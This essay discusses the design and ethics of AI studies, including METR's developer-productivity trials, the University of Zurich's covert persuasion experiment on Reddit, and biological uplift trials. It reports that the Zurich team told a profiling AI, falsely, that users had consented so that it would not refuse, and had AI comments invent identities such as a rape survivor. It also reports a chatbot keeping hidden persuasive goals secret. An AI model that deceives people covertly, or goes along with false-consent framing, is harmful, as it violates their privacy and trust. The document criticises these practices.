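Experts who know a task very well may gain less from AI than other people do. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large public software projects and had an average of five years' experience on their own project, and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.

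The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. But across the 246 tasks, those where AI was allowed took 19% longer. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%, which was even further off than the programmers' own forecast.

The programmers' familiarity with the work seems to have been part of the reason, since the slowdown was larger on kinds of task they knew well, though Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) gave 96 Google engineers a task chosen by the researchers and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. The two trials differed in their AI tools, their tasks and the participants' knowledge of the code, so the difference in results can't be attributed to expertise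 alone.

The 246 tasks in the METR trial came from only 16 programmers, one of whom contributed 28 tasks and another two. How far the result extends to other programmers depends mostly on the number of programmers, not the number of tasks. A single person can also change a finding about a subgroup. In the paper, the only programmer who had reported more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the trial, worked about 25% faster with AI, which commentators could easily have read as proof that the others just needed practice. Then a second programmer corrected their own report, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. That programmer had been slower with AI, and including them reduced the speed-up among experienced users to roughly zero.

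METR (2026) began repeating the experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and found recruitment much harder. The new trial had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much faster AI made people.

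Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

Suppose AI cuts the time by 50% on a third of a programmer's tasks and by 10% on the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long by hand. The true average saving is (50 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 23%. If the programmer holds back every task in the first group from the trial, the trial finds a saving of only 10%. This is the same selection error that affects panels, but here it affects the choice of tasks as well as people.

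METR concludes that its results probably understate the benefit. That is likely, but the conclusion assumes that the programmers were right about where AI helps them, and in the first trial they were wrong even about whether it helped. Programmers may refuse to work without AI because it makes the work more pleasant. Becker and colleagues found that 69% of their programmers kept using Cursor after a trial in which AI had slowed them down on average. Still, the tools had improved greatly by early 2026, and METR thinks that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then. The 19% slowdown describes the tools of early 2025 and should no longer be quoted as a fact about AI.

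METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. It mainly suggests running a shorter, more intensive experiment, perhaps with higher pay. Another option is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, which stops programmers from holding work back but loses the realism of the original design. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent them from choosing tasks, but METR expects that even fewer keen AI users would agree to it. The problem will spread to other professions as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because experts in the control condition will have to work in a way they have given up.

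### Finding experts and checking them

Anyone can claim to be an expert, so researchers look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as results from major debating competitions or the history of a public software project, which records who contributed what. The programmers in the first METR trial had made an average of 1,500 changes to their own projects. A degree is easy to check but is weaker evidence of practical skill, so OpenAI also required laboratory experience.

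These records show that people are good at something close to the task. A tournament on the task itself is a more direct test, but each person needs many attempts before the results reflect skill more than luck. Tournaments are also expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues had to recruit 2,634 persuadees to pick the winners before the main experiment began.

Each way of finding experts introduces its own bias. METR found its first programmers partly through its staff's professional networks, and people who know the researchers may share their opinions about AI. A firm that supplies canvassers may send its best people, or whoever is available. Employers can provide many specialists quickly, as Google did for Paradis and colleagues, but Google also made the tools being tested, and its engineers may have known them better than outsiders would.

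Researchers can also recruit through expert marketplaces, which keep lists of specialists and sell their time by the hour. This saves months of searching, but applicants have a financial reason to exaggerate their qualifications, and the researcher depends on the company's checks, much as with a marketplace for survey respondents. A short test of the relevant skill before random assignment would be a better safeguard than a CV. Specialists who sign up may also differ from colleagues who are too busy or too well paid to do so.

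Experts also need monitoring during the study, because they have the skill and often the motive to get around the rules. Becker and colleagues dropped one programmer for widespread cheating. Among the remaining programmers, they found forbidden AI use in three of 54 screen recordings, at least one apparently accidental. Few studies of experts check self-reports as well as this one, which compared the hours programmers reported with the length of the recordings. The estimated slowdown was almost the same with both measures (24% and 25%).

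Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and the data behind their estimates. They withheld the other conversations under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, because the conversations often contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive AI. Other researchers can recalculate AI's lead over the debaters, but they can't read most of the conversations to judge how well the experts argued.

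## Ethical review of studies that may cause harm

Experiments on persuasion, deception and uplift can leave participants misinformed, upset or better able to do something dangerous. Before most of these experiments begin, an ethics board decides whether the researchers may go ahead and what they must change first. In the United States, the main regulations for these boards are called the Common Rule. *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, requires a board to have at least five members, including one with mainly non-scientific concerns and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project can't take part in reviewing it.

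### What a board weighs

A board normally expects participants to understand what they are agreeing to and to consent in advance. It also checks that the researchers have kept risks as low as a sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given any benefit to participants and the importance of what the study may reveal. The researchers must protect participants' privacy and choose participants fairly, taking particular care with people who are easy to pressure, such as those short of money. These could include panel members who live on survey income, for whom losing pay over suspected AI use is a serious matter.

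Much depends on whether a study carries more than "minimal risk", which the Common Rule defines by comparison with the harm and discomfort of daily life. People hear political arguments and sales pitches every day, so one conversation with a persuasive chatbot will usually count as minimal. But the definition concerns the risk to one person, and

expected number harmed = number of participants × chance of harm to each

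Hackenburg and colleagues' *Levers* experiments drew participants from 42,357 Prolific accounts. If talking with the AI seriously upset one person in 10,000, a study of that size would harm about four people. Smaller studies harm fewer people, but a study too small to detect the effect it is testing for exposes participants to that risk with little scientific benefit.

Participants cannot fully consent to a study that involves deception, because the researchers are hiding part of it from them. The usual compromise is to tell participants beforehand that the researchers will withhold or misstate something, and then explain everything in a debriefing.

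### The exemption for benign interventions

Many persuasion experiments in the United States do not go through full review, because the Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions". The exemption covers only adults who agree in advance, and researchers may collect only spoken or written answers and recordings. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. If the data could identify participants and a leak could harm them, a review board must still check the privacy protections.

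A study that deceives participants about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they were told beforehand that they would be unaware of or misled about that nature or purpose, and then agreed to take part. Salvi and colleagues came close to meeting this condition in their bookshop experiment by recruiting only Prolific members who had agreed to studies involving deception.

An official advisory committee explained how it would apply the exemption in recommendations published by HHS (2017). It took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day, although researchers can collect data for longer. Its examples show where it drew the line:

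| Study | Exempt? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diners who know the study is hiding something get one of two tipping policies | Yes | Brief and harmless, and they agreed to the deception |
| Students use a simulated dating app, and a fake date rejects them | No | Likely to humiliate them |
| Nursing home patients hear music every night for two weeks | No | Not brief |
| Researchers film pedestrians while changing the timing of a crossing signal | No | No agreement in advance |

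Yale exempted Chen and colleagues' experiments comparing seven AI models. A typical participant had one seven-turn conversation, which easily fits the committee's interpretation. The WhatsApp study in which an AI posed as a new friend for a week would not fit, because it lasted too long and might have left some participants feeling humiliated.

The Common Rule applies only to research that a US federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. A company that studies its own chatbot with its own money may therefore fall outside it, though state or foreign law may still apply. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that research without federal funding may not require formal review, but advise seeking it anyway. The rule's definition of research may exclude more company work, because it covers only investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that tests two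 sales pitches on its users just to find out which sells more can argue that it isn't doing research. A company might therefore run an experiment on millions of customers without review, even though a university team might have to justify the same experiment to a board before running it on 500 paid volunteers.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known ethics dispute over AI persuasion concerns a study that an ethics committee had reviewed. The study took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the forum had 3.8 million members.

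In April 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich asked a faculty ethics committee to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the project had four parts, one of which would place AI agents in online forums. The committee called that part "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

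The committee could only advise. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said that the committee's assessments are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. By contrast, a board acting under the Common Rule can forbid a study or require changes before approving it.

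The researchers ran the experiment without telling the forum's users or moderators. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that it lasted from November 2024 to March 2025 and that the team used dozens of accounts. The AI wrote more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In some, it claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content before posting it.

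They also used a second AI to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories, so that the comments could be tailored to them. The instructions to this AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, and added that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers presumably included these statements so that the model would not refuse.

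According to Notebookcheck, the moderators also said that the ethics committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without approval. If that is right, the committee never had the chance to assess the profiling, which was the greatest threat to users' privacy.

The researchers had planned to tell the moderators about the experiment after it ended. When they did, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The moderators announced the experiment publicly on April 26, 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports about 1,500 comments on the announcement, some about trust. The moderators also complained to the university and, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, asked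 it to block publication of the research, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly.

The university formally warned the lead researcher before the moderators went public. It declined to block publication, saying this was outside the committee's remit. It also argued that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands.

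Within days, the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It promised to investigate and said that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations. The team had shared an anonymous draft of its findings. Public access to the draft ended on April 30, but Retraction Watch kept a copy. Anyone who cites the results is relying on that draft, which was never peer reviewed.

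### The arguments for and against it

The researchers argued that the study needed realistic conditions. People in paid experiments know they are being studied, and the team said that disclosing the AI would have made its study unfeasible. It called the lack of field experiments an "unacceptable gap" in knowledge, and argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. It also pointed out that people come to r/changemyview to hear arguments against their own views, so participants had invited the arguments they received.

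Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion at the time came from conversations with paid participants, which left a real gap in evidence about ordinary use. Eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary use later proved to have far less effect than one conversation with a paid participant. Research on r/changemyview could fill only part of the gap, because its users had asked for someone to change their minds and may react quite differently from people who never asked.

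The invented identities are much harder to defend. Someone who had survived a rape might have confided in the fake survivor or changed a deeply held view because of a false story. The false stories also make the results harder to interpret. If a comment changed someone's mind, the reason could be the AI's argument or the made-up experience, which a human liar could also have invented. The team could have banned false biographies and still tested whether AI arguments persuade people.

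Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim that the study was low risk and called it one of the worst ethics violations she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether it could still serve its purpose if users can no longer trust that they are arguing with people. Reviewers who consider participants one at a time can easily miss this kind of harm, because a thousand comments may have little effect on most of the people who read them and still damage a forum that millions use.

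The Zurich team also had alternatives. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and they listed earlier studies in which the forum had taken part. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on the forum's users. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators to announce that AI comments might appear during the coming year, without saying which comments they were. This would have made users more suspicious and the experiment somewhat less realistic, but users who objected could have stayed away. If the moderators had refused, the team should have looked for another forum.

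In the United States, the study would not have qualified for the exemption because the users never agreed to take part. A review board can waive consent for some minimal-risk studies that researchers could not practicably run otherwise, so American rules might not have barred the study entirely. But a board seems unlikely to have granted a waiver for the part involving a fake rape survivor.

### Covert persuasion with consent

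Velez and colleagues also hid an AI's persuasive aim, but only from people who had joined a study. During the consent process, they told participants how long the study would take, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. They did not reveal which topic the AI would argue about or who would get the persuasive version. Both Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt.

Participants could talk to the chatbot about anything for three months, so some were likely to bring up a crisis or ask for something dangerous. The researchers built a system that alerted them immediately to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that they could respond. This protected participants but reduced their privacy, because the team's dashboard displayed their conversations, more than 200,000 in the eight-week treatment period alone. Some participants had also uploaded a summary of their preferences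 and past conversations from another chatbot. The Zurich team could notice that one of its comments had distressed someone only if that person replied.

The exemption is still somewhat surprising. Velez and colleagues do not say which category the universities applied. The advisory committee did not consider two weeks of music in a nursing home brief, so on its reading an eight-week intervention is not brief either. But the committee's recommendations are not law, and the universities may have used another category or read "brief" differently. The universities might also have pointed out that the AI raised the topic in only a few conversations, and only for a sentence or two.

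It is also debatable whether participants who saw the warning had agreed to be deceived. A person told that a study may contain persuasive information could expect an advertisement or an article, but might not expect their everyday assistant to have instructions, under the heading "Private confidential goals", to argue against that person's opinion. In simulated tests, the main model kept those instructions secret when asked. A clearer warning could have said that the researchers would hide some of the chatbot's aims. This would have made participants a little more watchful, but they were already somewhat suspicious, and the effect of the covert persuasion was so small that the main conclusion would probably have held.

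A departmental ethics committee at Oxford and a board at the UK AI Security Institute both reviewed the British contest between AI and expert persuaders. All participants gave informed consent, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell the people being persuaded whether their partner was a human or an AI. The institute funded the work and employs several of the researchers, so its board was less independent than the Oxford committee, though it may have known more about the dangers of persuasive AI.

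### Whether debriefing undoes the effect

A debriefing is supposed to return participants to roughly where they started, but participants who learn that an AI was trying to persuade them can't tell from that alone which of its claims were false. In the expert contest, the accuracy of the AI's claims varied widely between models, but participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were wrong (correlation 0.05). Someone who can't spot false claims during the conversation is unlikely to identify them afterwards with only a general warning.

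In an early test on their chatbot service, Velez and colleagues covertly presented social media in a favourable light, and 60% of the resulting shift in attitudes remained three weeks later (0.101 of 0.168 standard deviations). They could hardly have told participants about the covert persuasion during those three weeks without spoiling the main experiment. Their ethics statement describes consent and monitoring but does not mention a debriefing.

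Lasting effects are more worrying when the AI argues for something false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In it, an AI instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory increased belief in it among people who had been unsure. A corrective conversation, in which the AI argued against the theory, then reversed the new belief.

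That is encouraging, and it makes the experiment easier to defend. But it is evidence for correction by conversation, which is a much stronger remedy than the paragraph of text most participants get as a debriefing. A belief that weakens right after a correction could also return once people forget the correction but still remember the story.

A correction also helps only the people who receive it:

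share of the effect left = 1 − (share debriefed × share of the effect that the debriefing removes)

If 95% of participants reach the debriefing and it removes 90% of the effect for them, 14.5% of the effect remains on average (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). After a conversation that moved people by 10 points, the average participant would still be 1.45 points closer to the AI's position. The 95% figure is realistic for a debriefing on the last page, since between 3.5% and 5% of participants in the expert contest left after being matched with a partner and before the final rating. A panel study can send the debriefing to people who left early. The Zurich team could not contact everyone who read its comments, and readers who missed the moderators' announcement may still believe what the comments said.

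Researchers could test how well debriefings work by randomly giving some participants the usual written explanation and others a point-by-point correction, then asking everyone about their beliefs a month later. Participants who never heard the false claims would provide the baseline. Everyone could get the point-by-point correction at the end. A board could reasonably ask for a small test like this before it approves a study that would expose thousands of people to false claims.

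### Risks to people outside the study

Some studies endanger people who never take part, and ordinary review is poorly suited to weighing these risks. The Common Rule's criteria for approval concern "risks to subjects". The rule also instructs boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. It does take some account of outsiders, because institutions must report unexpected problems involving risks to "subjects or others". But it gives a board little basis for rejecting a study because a reader might misuse the findings.

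Without that limit, a board could block research because its members disliked the policies the results might support. In an uplift trial, however, the limit may exclude the largest risk from the board's review.

Persuasion research has a milder version of the same problem. A transcript paired with the participant's ratings before and after the conversation is a labelled example of what does or doesn't change minds. With thousands of these, a developer could train a model to predict which replies persuade people most, then train a chatbot to favour them. The UK AI Security Institute has a policy of withholding transcripts, partly to prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues published measures computed from the conversations, such as the number of claims, but other researchers can't independently recount the claims. This is a real loss because the finding depends so heavily on them.

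Uplift trials can spread dangerous abilities in two ways: by teaching participants and by informing readers. For the first,

expected number of misusers = number trained × chance that each later misuses the skill

If one person in 100,000 would misuse laboratory skills, about one in every 650 trials of 153 people would train such a person. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one. The calculation also overstates the risk a trial adds, since half of the participants in the Active Site trial already studied biological sciences and could have learned many of the same skills in an ordinary course. Even so, a very small chance of misuse matters if it could cause an epidemic.

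Screening participants lowers the chance of misuse. OpenAI's early trial with GPT-4 required criminal background checks and confidentiality agreements. The criteria Hong and colleagues list for the Active Site trial are less strict. They exclude people who couldn't complete biosafety training or who refused random assignment, safety rules or study rules, but they don't include a background check. A check would probably add little protection, because someone planning a first serious crime has no record to find. Strict vetting also changes the sample by removing people with old convictions and people who dislike being investigated, most of whom are harmless.

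Harmless substitute tasks do more to reduce the danger. Hong and colleagues used cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria and a virus that does not cause disease. They also kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody could carry the product of one through the others to make something dangerous. At Los Alamos, participants got bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a task should be safe even if beginners make likely mistakes, which rules out harmless ingredients that become dangerous when mixed.

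These precautions make the results less realistic. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, someone who completes three separate exercises has not shown that they can combine them into one project. Romero-Severson and colleagues rightly put safety ahead of realism when choosing a task, because a trial that gave novices a real pathogen would create the danger it was supposed to measure.

Supervision addresses some of the remaining risk. At Los Alamos, staff watched participants for safety. In the Active Site trial, the AI models had no safety classifiers. Participants could use them only on the study's devices and during study hours, and the researchers recorded their use. None of these measures can stop participants from remembering what they learned.

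Advarra, an institutional review board outside Active Site, approved the trial. Hong and colleagues list only private funders, so the Common Rule probably did not require this approval. A separate board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design. It also assessed the risks of publishing, which ordinary review boards are told not to consider, and authorised publication.

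Two of the advisory board's ten members represented funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The Common Rule bars ethics board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but an advisory board doesn't have to follow that rule. The companies had an interest in the result, which was fairly reassuring about their products, so we can't infer from its publication whether the board would have released an alarming one. Researchers running future trials could address this by committing in advance to publish the overall success rates, whatever they are, and letting the advisers decide only which technical details to withhold.
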